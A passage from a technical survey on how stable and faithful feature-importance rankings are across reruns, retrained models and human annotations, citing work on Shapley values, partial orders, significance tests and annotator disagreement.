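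AXE also can't fully meet one of Rawal and colleagues' own principles, that a test should favour different explanations for two models that make similar predictions by different means. AXE uses only the dataset, the model's predictions on it and the explanation. If two models make identical predictions on every case in the data, AXE therefore gives any explanation the same score for both, even if one model relies on sex and the other on occupation. A high AXE score proves that the named features carry enough information to predict the model's outputs on cases like those in the data, but not that the model used them. This difference matters most for models that make nearly the same predictions.

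## Repeated runs and retrained models: whether a ranking is stable

A lender that retrains its credit model every month gets a series of models that make nearly the same predictions. If the ranking of influences for the same applicant changes from one month to the next, the new model may rely on different facts, or the explanation method may only have produced a different estimate. To find out which, the lender can separately rerun the method on the same model and input, alter the input slightly, and retrain the model.

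### Rerunning the method

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features requires the model's output for about a million combinations of features, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample of combinations. A second run draws a different sample and can rank the features differently.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, measured how much of a ranking is reliable despite this noise. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, picked 30 inputs from each, and ran two Shapley estimators 50 times on every input. After each run, they tested how many of the top ranks they could confirm. On German Credit, with a 5% limit on errors, they couldn't confirm even the first-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. In the best case, they confirmed the first six.

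More computation reduces this kind of instability, since four times as many samples halve the typical error. Retraining is usually a bigger problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares the two on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, or 435 pairs. It counts a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the runs order it differently from the majority. In 20 KernelSHAP runs on one fixed neural network, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and a larger set of reference inputs lowered this to 4%. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% were unstable.

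Each network also had its own split of the data into training and test cases, which accounts for some of that 87%. In a similar experiment with models made of decision trees, holding the split fixed lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

### Altering the input slightly

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes to an input can greatly change the influence scores for a neural network's output. A simple model shows why such results don't imply that a method is unfaithful, though critics often cite them as evidence that it is.

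Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second. For (0.99, 1.00), the gradients are swapped, so the ranking reverses even though the inputs are almost the same and the output is 1.00 both times. Both rankings are faithful, because a tiny change to the input affects the output only through the larger number.

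Shapley values from a reference input of zero also reverse the order, but the scores barely change, going from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. A ranking can be much less stable than the scores behind it because sorting discards the size of the gap between them.

### Near-equal models with almost identical features

Suppose a lender records income twice, once from tax returns (x₁) and once from bank deposits (x₂), and measures each as a distance from the average. One model computes f = 2x₁ and another computes g = 2x₂. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the average squared difference between the two models' outputs is 8 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.08. That is only 2% of the variance of either output, which is 4, so accuracy gives little reason to choose between the models.

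For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The two features therefore rank in opposite orders under f and g for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1.5. The table also gives the scores under conditional removal, assuming the two features are normally distributed.

| Model and removal | x₁ (tax return) | x₂ (bank deposits) |
|---|---|---|
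| f, interventional | 3 | 0 |
| g, interventional | 0 | 3 |
| f, conditional | 1.515 | 1.485 |
| g, conditional | 1.485 | 1.515 |

Both interventional rankings are faithful. If the tax figure were wrong, correcting it would change f's output but not g's.

SHAP uses only a model's outputs, yet f and g get opposite scores even though their outputs are almost the same on real applicants. This happens because interventional removal also runs the models on applicants who hardly exist. For an applicant with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, for example, f gives 3 and g gives 0. Conditional removal avoids such cases, and the scores then almost tie, but the order still reverses between the two models.

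Retraining a model sometimes changes the ranking of only a few features. In a simulation in *AICO* (2025), two features play identical roles. The order of these two varied slightly across independent training runs under several importance measures, but the ranking from the paper's own measure was otherwise stable.

### Models that predict the same class

Real models are rarely as simple as f and g. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained a logistic regression and four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) on each of 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds. On average, all five models predicted the same class for 68.3% of the test cases. The study compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models on those cases, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

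In a breakdown covering 20 datasets, two models compared on one test case differed on at least one of their top three features 76.8% of the time and had none in common 8.0% of the time. The paper formally defines two models as prediction-equivalent if they agree on every case in the dataset, but its experiments require agreement only on the case being compared. Agreement on the class is also a weak condition, since one model may put the probability of default at 51% and another at 99%. Their SHAP values then add up to different totals, so some of the disagreement may be about how likely default is as well as why.

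A pair counts toward the 76.8% even if only one of the three features differs, so the figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. With 20 features, two random top-three lists would differ 99.9% of the time and share no features 60% of the time. The models therefore agreed far more than expected by chance, but not enough to assume that a second model would have the same top three features.

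Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. This makes sense, because trees can represent interactions that a logistic regression can't. But the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the gap could come from the explanation methods. The results for neural networks also don't match this explanation well. In a further experiment, the correlation between two neural networks was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far from the 40% to 49% for models of different types. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation.

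In a control experiment, XGBoost models trained with different seeds on the same data had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that retraining doesn't contribute to the gap, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control probably compared each model with an exact copy of itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that XGBoost is fully deterministic unless it samples rows or columns at random, so 50 seeds gave 50 identical rankings.

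The disagreement can change the result of an audit. When predicting income on a census dataset, marital status, relationship and occupation mostly ranked highest for XGBoost, while education, sex and age ranked highest for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for reliance on sex would flag only the logistic regression. But "relationship" in this dataset includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost may be getting much of the same information from that feature.

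### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* generalizes the example of f and g. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features.

By the theorem, if one model scores feature j above feature k and another scores k above j, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. To prove this, suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features above the other. Because it is stable, it must use the same order for both models. But the models score the features in opposite orders, so the ranking contradicts one of them and is not faithful to both.

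The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single order fits two models that rank a pair oppositely. A deployed model still has a faithful order, which comes from sorting its own scores. A lender who uses f can truthfully rank x₁ first, and the existence of g doesn't make that ranking less accurate. But the lender can't present it as the ranking for every model that predicts equally well.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often models rank a pair in opposite orders. That has to come from data, which calls for more caution than the proofs do because the paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean can't check whether an idealized formula describes real models.

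One such formula covers gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses x₁, it also removes most of the error that x₂ could have corrected, so later trees are less likely to use x₂. If two similar features have a correlation of ρ, the formula predicts that the favoured feature's score will be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's. The paper tests this by counting how often the trees use each feature. A tree's depth is the largest number of checks it can apply to one input.

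| Correlation | Formula | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratios range from 1.30 to 2.49. At 0.3, the predicted ratio is too low. With the deepest trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so something else must cause most of the imbalance. The paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

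### How common instability is

The paper also surveys 77 public datasets. For each one, it trains 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on random samples of the rows and columns, then checks every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A dataset counts as unstable if at least three of the 20 models order some pair differently from the rest. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) are unstable.

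This is decent evidence that retraining often changes the order of some features, but a dataset counts as unstable even if its only unstable pair is near the bottom of the list. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances of containing an unstable one. The share of datasets that count as unstable is 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others. The survey also ranks features by their average importance over many cases, which may be more or less stable than the ranking for one applicant.

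A simulation of loan decisions comes closer to the applicant's situation. It used 25 models and five income-related features with correlations of 0.7. Of 6,602 denied applicants, 43.2% would get a different top reason for denial depending on the model. The features were designed to be hard to tell apart, so this figure isn't an estimate for real lenders.

Correlation alone doesn't make an order unstable. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped 2% of the time. In Lending Club loan data, the paper found three pairs of correlated features and no unstable pairs.

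Retraining also affects rankings of words. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable when the final stage of training was repeated with five random seeds for DistilBERT, a small language model. "Not" and "bad" were among the words that swapped places. The paper treats this result as preliminary, and the scores were attention weights, which may not measure influence at all.

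### Averaging over models

One remedy is to train many models with different seeds, average each feature's score across them, and rank the features by their averages. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends a version called DASH, which averages absolute SHAP values and leaves the deployed model unchanged.

The number of models needed to rank two features depends on how close their average scores are. Let Δ be the true difference between those averages, and let σ be the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. Averaging over M models reduces this standard deviation to σ/√M. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ². For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed.

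The paper reports that the order of this pair flipped 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages over 25 models and 0% with averages over 50. The 0% is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models and every average over 50 would use the same ones. According to the formula, an average over 50 new models would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

Averaging also makes a ranking less faithful to the model that made the decision. Suppose f and g both gain a third feature, savings, with a score of 2 for this applicant.

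| | x₁ (tax return) | x₂ (bank deposits) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| g | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Savings rank first in the average but second in both models. An applicant whom f turned down would hear that savings mattered most and that the two income figures mattered equally, and both statements would be false of f. They would be true if the lender based its decision on the average of the two models' outputs, because the SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of the separate models' SHAP values. A lender that wants both stability and faithfulness can therefore deploy the averaged model, but it would have to run several models for every decision.

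Averaging scores across models also tends to rank one feature above another when the two should tie. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five neural networks on data from a formula in which x₁ and x₂ have interchangeable roles. For an input where the two were equal, the average scores were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁. x₂ ranked first in four of the five networks, but the exception was the second most accurate.

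### Partial orders

Laberge and colleagues propose stating only what all good models agree on. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a type of model and a tolerance, and consider every model of that type whose error on the training data is within the tolerance.
2. Check that all these models put the output on the same side of the average, so that there is one question to answer, such as why the price is low.
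3. Keep only the features whose scores have the same sign in every model.
4. Put one feature above another only if its score is at least as large in absolute size in every model.
5. Draw the result as a diagram with arrows, and leave out the arrow wherever the models conflict.

The procedure can check infinitely many good models without training them all. For each pair of features, it looks for the good model that comes closest to reversing their order. If that model doesn't reverse it, no good model does. For linear regression, a formula gives the answer directly. Laberge and colleagues also cover additive models (sums of one-feature curves), kernel ridge regression and random forests.

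They tried the procedure on the sale prices of 1,446 houses. The good models' predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of these models, its low quality rating and small first floor were among the main reasons for the low price. The lack of a garage also lowered the best-fitting model's prediction, but it didn't lower the predictions of some other good models, so the garage is missing from the diagram.

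Unlike an average, a partial order contains only statements that are also true of the deployed model, provided that this model is of the chosen type and within the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues prove that the averaged rankings never contradict the partial order, as long as the averaged models also meet these conditions. There is therefore a strong case for treating the partial order as the part that conflicting rankings share.

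The diagram may leave out what the reader most needs to know. In the savings example, x₁ has a positive score in f but 0 in g, and x₂ has the reverse. Step 3 removes both, so the diagram shows only savings, even though both models rank an income figure first. Treating the two income figures as one feature solves this, because income then scores 3 in both models and ranks above savings. In the house-price test, Laberge and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only one feature from each highly correlated pair, so the test left out the hardest cases.

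The diagram also depends on the tolerance. A larger tolerance admits more models, and a statement must hold in all of them, so fewer statements remain. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of remaining statements against the tolerance and choose a point where a slightly larger tolerance wouldn't remove many more. This is sensible but somewhat arbitrary. A missing arrow is also easy to misread. Laberge and colleagues suggest that it could mean "equally important", but x₁ and x₂ aren't equally important in f or in g.

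### Significance tests for ranks

The tests by Goldwasser and Hooker address sampling noise in the scores of a single model. They use each feature's estimated score and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between runs. To check whether the top-ranked feature could have come first by luck, the procedure compares it with every feature below it, adjusting for the fact that it was chosen because it came first. If every comparison is significant, the procedure confirms the top rank and moves on to the second, continuing until it reaches a rank it can't confirm.

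Suppose three features have scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.23, each with a standard error of 0.02. The first two differ by 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is 2.1, above the 1.96 required for an error limit of 5%, so the first rank is confirmed. The ratio for the second and third features is only 0.35, so a report should leave those two unordered. If their estimated scores stayed the same, it would take about 31 times as many samples to separate them.

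Repeating a test as samples are added, until the result is significant, makes a false confirmation more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is a stricter test that remains valid however often someone checks the result. The other discards the samples for a pair of features that failed the test and draws a larger set. In their experiments, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits whenever the procedures finished. With an error limit of 10%, however, the stricter test couldn't confirm the order of the top five features for at least one input in each of the five datasets. If two features have exactly the same score, no amount of sampling can justify ranking one above the other.

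Using these tests means losing the lower part of the ranking, which matters little if that part was mostly noise. More importantly, the tests can't detect differences between models. With enough samples, they would confirm both that x₁ ranks first in f and that x₂ ranks first in g. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a related test that treats each retrained model as one sample and reports a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its standard error. The result describes the training procedure, so, like an average, it is limited as an answer about one deployed model.

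### Rankings of training examples

The same problems arise when the influences are training examples. The most direct way to score an example is to remove it, retrain the model and measure how much the output changes. With a million examples, this would take a million retrainings.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They start from the trained model's weights and calculate the gradient of the model's error on each example, which measures how that error changes as the weights change. They then divide the gradient by the curvature of the total error, which measures how sharply the total error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. This gives an estimated shift in the weights, which is used to calculate how the output would change.

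The simplest case is a model that predicts the average of its training values. If those values are 1, 2 and 9, the model predicts 4. Removing 9 would change the prediction by −2.5, removing 1 would change it by +1.5 and removing 2 would change it by +1. The influence function estimates these changes as −1.67, +1 and +0.67. Each estimate is two-thirds of the actual change, so the order is correct.

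This model has only one best setting, so retraining it always gives the same result. A neural network has many good settings, and training may stop before it reaches any of them exactly. Each example's influence depends on where training ended, so another run can rank the examples differently. Suppose one lender trains a model on x₁ alone and another trains one on x₂ alone, and both end up with a weight of about 2. One training example has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a true outcome of 2. The first model predicts about 6, so this example has a strong influence on its weight. The second predicts about 2, so the example has almost no influence. It may be near the top of the first model's ranking and near the bottom of the second's.

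Variation between retrained models also makes such a ranking hard to check. Suppose removing an example lowers a probability by 0.002 on average, while runs on identical data typically differ from their average by 0.01. Detecting the effect at the 5% significance level would take about 190 runs with the example and 190 without it. Even a few full retrainings of a large language model are rarely affordable.

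Duplicates in the training data cause another problem, which more runs can't solve. If a document appears twice, removing just one copy may change almost nothing, so both copies rank low even if the output depends on the model having seen the document at least once. The same interaction occurred in the credit model where either of two factors was enough. Shapley values would split the credit between the copies, and Goldwasser and Hooker note that their tests also apply to Shapley values for training data. The tests can confirm the order of those values, but not that splitting the credit is the right way to treat duplicates.

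### Why a stable ranking can be false

Gradient×Input has no random step, so it gives the same ranking every time it is run on the same model and input, even when that ranking is wrong. In the simplest test by Bastings and colleagues, it usually ranked another word above the planted token that determined BERT's output.

A ranking can also be stable across retrained models and still be wrong. If every model learned the same shortcut and the method ranked it low each time, the rankings would agree but be wrong. Averaging them would keep the error, because it only removes differences between runs. A significance test would also support the wrong ranking, because the standard error measures how much the scores vary around their average, not how far that average is from the truth.

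A method can even be stable because its rankings don't depend on the model, which the check with random weights is meant to detect. Such a method would give the same ranking after retraining even if the new model relied on different influences and a faithful ranking would have to change.

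## Human rankings, and what agreement with them shows

A ranking can stay the same across reruns and retraining and still be false, so researchers often look for a standard outside the model. They usually choose the words that people marked as reasons for a label. An explanation method does well by this standard if it ranks the marked words near the top. The standard makes sense only if different people mark roughly the same words.

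### How far annotators agree

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that made a post offensive or hateful. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.49 among three annotators per post on the English collection, HateXplain, and 0.62 between two experts on a Portuguese one.

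Agreement is higher in some datasets. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for film reviews and 0.64 for judgments of grammar. But the two annotators in those cases only checked words that a language model had already marked, and a person is more likely to accept a reasonable answer than to arrive at the same one unaided. Training also raises agreement. The annotators for *X-MuTeST* (2026), another hate speech dataset, started at 61–80% agreement, which rose after extra guidance and a second attempt. They may have made fewer mistakes, or only learned a shared convention about which words to mark.

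The instructions also affect how many words people mark and how much they agree. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* gave carefully selected workers 100 film reviews, told them the correct label of each, and tried seven sets of instructions. Workers told to mark every word whose removal would lower their confidence in the label marked 21% of the words, while those shown examples with whole phrases marked chose 45%. The removal instruction produced the highest agreement, and showing examples did not raise agreement. Most of these patterns did not recur on a second dataset of common-sense questions, where workers generally agreed more.

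The study then compared the workers' marks with the top words from five explanation methods. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance level, between each method and whichever of the three workers matched it best.

| Method | Removal instruction | Examples with whole phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 0.41 |
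| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients comes first under one instruction and third under the other, although the model and its scores are the same in both columns. The choice of instruction would therefore change which method comes out best in a benchmark. Occlusion scores well below the gradient methods even under the removal instruction, which should favor it because occlusion measures the effect of removing a word. The workers were predicting the effect on their own confidence, which may differ from the effect on the model's output.

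### Same label, different reasons

People can agree on a label and still give different reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked whether these reasons differ between demographic groups. Their 744 annotators fell into six groups by ethnicity (Black, Latino or white) and age (under 36 or over 37). One person from each group labelled every text and marked the words that supported the label. All six chose the same label for 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film review sentences and 161 of 500 common-sense questions, and the researchers compared the marked words only on those texts.

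The marks still differed. White annotators' marks were closest to everyone else's on average, and young Black annotators' were the furthest away, especially on the reviews. One question asked where people would stand in a line outside, and the answer was a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person might justify this answer with "people standing" and another with "a line outside".

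They also compared the marks with rankings from 16 language models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.29, and the best-matched and worst-matched groups were 0.054 apart. On reviews, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones, except among white annotators on film reviews. Larger models predicted the labels better but matched people less well in most comparisons.

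The differences between groups need some caution. Only one person per group marked each text, so the data can't show how much two members of the same group would have differed. All 16 models were also compared with the same marks, so similar results across models are not independent confirmations. And 0.054 is small compared with the distance between every group and the models. The study gives good evidence that a benchmark's result depends on who marked the words, but weaker evidence about how much of that is due to age or ethnicity.

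Even one person's reasons can change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which five annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text, and then whether it followed from a picture. The study examined 850 pairs of explanations, from 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and picture. Annotators kept their label and gave a similar reason in 234 pairs, and kept their label but gave a different reason in 157. These figures show that a person's reason can't be inferred from the label, but they don't estimate how often people change their reasons in general, because the items weren't typical and the annotators had new evidence in front of them.

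*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found a similar asymmetry between annotators. Those who reason in the same way tend to choose the same label, but choosing the same label is weaker evidence that they reason in the same way.

Some of this variation is error. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset meant to separate errors from real differences by having annotators check one another. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for the labels they had given to about 500 items, then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Several conflicting explanations can pass this check. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) goes further and treats an annotator's way of explaining as a personal habit that a model can learn to imitate.

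Most benchmarks discard differences between annotators by taking a majority vote. If three annotators mark A and B, B and C, and A and C, the majority vote marks all three words, which none of them did. Muscato and colleagues prefer to keep the share of annotators who marked each word. This preserves more information, but the resulting ranking may still match no single annotator's, much as an average over retrained models may match no single model's.

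### Why people single out different causes

Two people who name different reasons can both be right, because nobody names every cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, mentions a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, with a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. People asked to explain such an accident select a few causes and tend to prefer recent, abnormal or intentional ones.

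Which causes people select also depends on the alternative they have in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw on earlier work, including Germund Hesslow's from 1988, for the view that "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?" "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank at all, but not why he drank water instead of tea. He might have chosen water because he hates tea. Listeners infer the alternative from context, so two people can rank the same causes differently because they inferred different alternatives.

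Moral rules affect the choice as well. In a 2008 experiment, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails to the faculty. One morning, an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

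The assistant and the professor each took a pen on the same morning, as people in their positions usually did, but only the professor broke a rule by doing so. If the receptionist would have had a pen had either of them refrained, remove-one, add-one and the Shapley value give their acts equal scores. No scoring method that satisfies the symmetry axiom can reproduce the participants' ranking, which put the professor above the assistant even though the participants understood how the pens ran out.

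Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain such results by saying that people judge causes by the alternatives that come to mind. Norms, which here include both what is usual and what is right, make some alternatives seem more relevant than others. For example, "What if the professor had bought his own pen?" comes to mind more easily than "What if the assistant had gone without?"

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turn this idea into a measure. In their account, a person imagines a cause as present or absent, with probabilities that reflect how normal each is. When the person imagines it absent, the cause passes a test if the outcome would not have happened with everything else unchanged. When the person imagines it present, the cause passes if the outcome would still happen when the other causes vary as they normally do. The strength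 of the cause is its overall probability of passing.

To apply the measure to the credit model's joint penalty for short history and high utilization, suppose 10% of applicants have a short history and 50% independently have high utilization. If the penalty requires both, short history always passes when the person imagines it absent (0.9) and passes half the time when the person imagines it present (0.1 × 0.5), for a total of 0.95.

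| Penalty | Short history | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Either is enough | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The rare factor ranks first when both factors are necessary and last when either is enough, while each factor has a Shapley value of 2 in both models. The second row shows an effect that Icard and colleagues call abnormal deflation, which their measure predicted and two studies then confirmed in people's judgments.

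*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) offers another explanation of the same pattern, in which speakers pick the cause that would be most useful to a listener who wants to manipulate the outcome. *MoCa* (2023) lists further factors that influence which cause people choose. For instance, people favour actions over failures to act, and they take into account what those involved knew.

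These experiments concern events in stories, so they don't show that annotators choose words in the same way. If they do, annotators explaining a label would tend to skip ordinary words that mattered. A faithful ranking could then differ from an annotator's without either being mistaken.

### Shortcuts that no annotator would mark

Even when a method and the annotators agree, the method may not be faithful to the model. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as evidence of faithfulness. They reason that people can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who already understood that reasoning would not need the explanation. Annotators can say how the model should have decided, but an explanation method also has to explain the model's wrong outputs, which the model may well have based on something that no annotator would accept as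 a reason.

Their second paper gives the invented example of a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly labels it negative because "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label. But few people would give the name of a country as the reason for a negative label, so annotators would mark "disappointed" as the reason instead.

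The model in the example has two parts. The first selects some words, and the second assigns a label using only those words. Researchers often count the selected words as a faithful explanation by design, since the second part receives no other input. But here the first part learned to select the words that people mark. It determines the label "negative" from the word "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the second part, which assigns the same label. The explanation matches the human one perfectly but omits "Iran", the word that determined the label.

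Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in three real systems of this kind. They trained a classifier to predict each system's output from the positions of the selected words alone. For short film reviews with two possible labels, the classifier was right 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For news articles on four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25%. The positions therefore contain information about the output that a reader wouldn't look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems use it.

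A match with human marks could still be some evidence if there were independent reasons to think the model relies on the same words as people. For example, the model might keep the right label when an editor changes everything except the sentiment words. But then most of the evidence comes from the edits. A match alone is weak evidence, because even a ranking that ignores the model can match human highlights, as the position rankings of Tongloy and colleagues did.

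### Explanations as claims to a reader

The best argument for a human standard also comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, though it is about how readers understand an explanation, not which words they would have marked. People treat an explanation as a claim about how the model works. If they understand it to mean something false, it has failed, even if it accurately describes some step of the computation. The selected word "disappointed" accurately records what the second part of the model received, but a reader will take it to mean that the review's disappointment led to the label, which is false.

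Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to be faithful as its readers will interpret it. They describe two common ways to read highlighted words. Readers may take them as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support it. A system that selects words first and then predicts from them does not guarantee that either reading is correct, because the part that selects the words may already have made the decision.

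Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different sequence to fit the second reading. The model labels the full text, another component selects some words, and a check confirms that the model produces the same label from those words alone. The highlighted words are then evidence for the label, as they appear to be, but they can leave out something important. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative label, it passes the check, and a reader looking for bias won't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the selected words are complete, so a user has to know that they aren't.

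The same requirement applies to rankings. For example, an applicant might mistake a list of Shapley values for a list of what to fix first. Only a study of readers can show whether they make this mistake.

Experts can also use their own ranking to test the model. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and a method ranks the hospital's name, printed in a corner of the image, as a stronger influence on the diagnosis than anything in the lungs. A radiologist knows that the name is not a symptom. If removal tests or edited images confirm that the model depends on the name, the mismatch between the two rankings counts against the model. Without such a check, the method could equally be at fault. A developer who prefers methods that agree with radiologists would discard the ranking that revealed the problem.

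This use requires an expert who knows the right grounds for a decision. That is realistic for reading an X-ray, but less so for a task where careful annotators disagree about the grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to design systems to give plausible explanations, because a persuasive explanation makes a model's errors look right.

### Whether plausible rankings pass faithfulness tests

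Faithful rankings may still be plausible. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six explanation methods on two language models and three tasks: film reviews, spoken-style requests and newsgroup posts. They measured faithfulness with removal tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility by comparing each ranking with one by GPT-4, a language model that stood in for a human expert.

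GPT-4's rankings, used as a substitute for human ones, agreed closely with those of one researcher in language processing. On 74 to 86 texts for each model and task, the rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 for film reviews and 0.83 and 0.86 for requests. A comparison with one person can't show that GPT-4's rankings would match a second person's. They may also reflect what language models in general treat as important.

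The Shapley value and LIME did best on the faithfulness tests overall. On the two short-text tasks, more than 60% of their top four words were also in GPT-4's top four, and Lu and Ma conclude that a method can be both faithful and plausible. But the average text in these tasks has only seven to nine words, so two random lists of four would share about 45% to 54% of their words. Across all the words in a text, the rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

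GPT-4's own ranking did surprisingly well on the faithfulness tests. On newsgroup posts labelled by BERT, the comprehensiveness scores were 0.89 for the Shapley value, 0.69 for LIME, 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.27 for Gradient×Input and 0.22 for integrated gradients. GPT-4 had only the text and its label, with no access to BERT, so its ranking can't be a description of BERT's computation. Yet removing the words it named changed BERT's output more than removing the top words from Gradient×Input or integrated gradients, which did have access. On this task, BERT's output seems to depend on the words a sensible reader would name.

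This may not hold on other tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* covers tasks that involve two texts, such as checking a claim against evidence. Explanations that linked phrases across the two texts agreed better with human annotators than lists of single words did, but scored worse on comprehensiveness. Lists of single words often agreed with the annotators less than random choices did. This may be because people solve these tasks by matching phrases, which a list of separate words can't represent.

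Muscato and colleagues trained models' attention weights to match the words that annotators had marked, with mixed results. On HateXplain, the version that matched the marked words best (0.68 out of 1) also did best on sufficiency, but a version that matched them less well (0.50) did better on comprehensiveness (0.48 to 0.41). On the Portuguese data, one version was best on all three measures. Because the models were trained to match the annotators, a close match shows only that the training worked, so any evidence of faithfulness has to come from the other two measures.

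James Mullenbach and colleagues (2018) built CAML, a model that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. For each code, several methods extracted a short passage as the explanation, and one clinician judged whether the passages were informative.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, later trained simple linear models to imitate the outputs of a successor, DR-CAML, and took explanations from the linear models. They trained a classifier on the clinician's old ratings and collected no new ones. The classifier predicted held-out ratings correctly 67.2% of the time. It labelled 65 of 99 explanations from the linear models as informative, compared with 48 from DR-CAML. When the researchers took the classifier's uncertainty into account, the ranges were 39 to 59 and 34 to 52,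 which overlap heavily.

The clinician's original ratings included a comparison more directly relevant to faithfulness. One method extracted the passage most similar to the official description of the code, without using any model's reasoning. In the published results, it scored 48 and CAML's explanations scored 46. The records no longer showed which method had produced which passage, and when Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to reconstruct the scores, they got 48 for the similarity method and 54 for CAML. In both sets of scores, the clinician found passages chosen without CAML's reasoning about as informative as CAML's own.

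## Language models: rankings of words, reasoning steps and stated reasons

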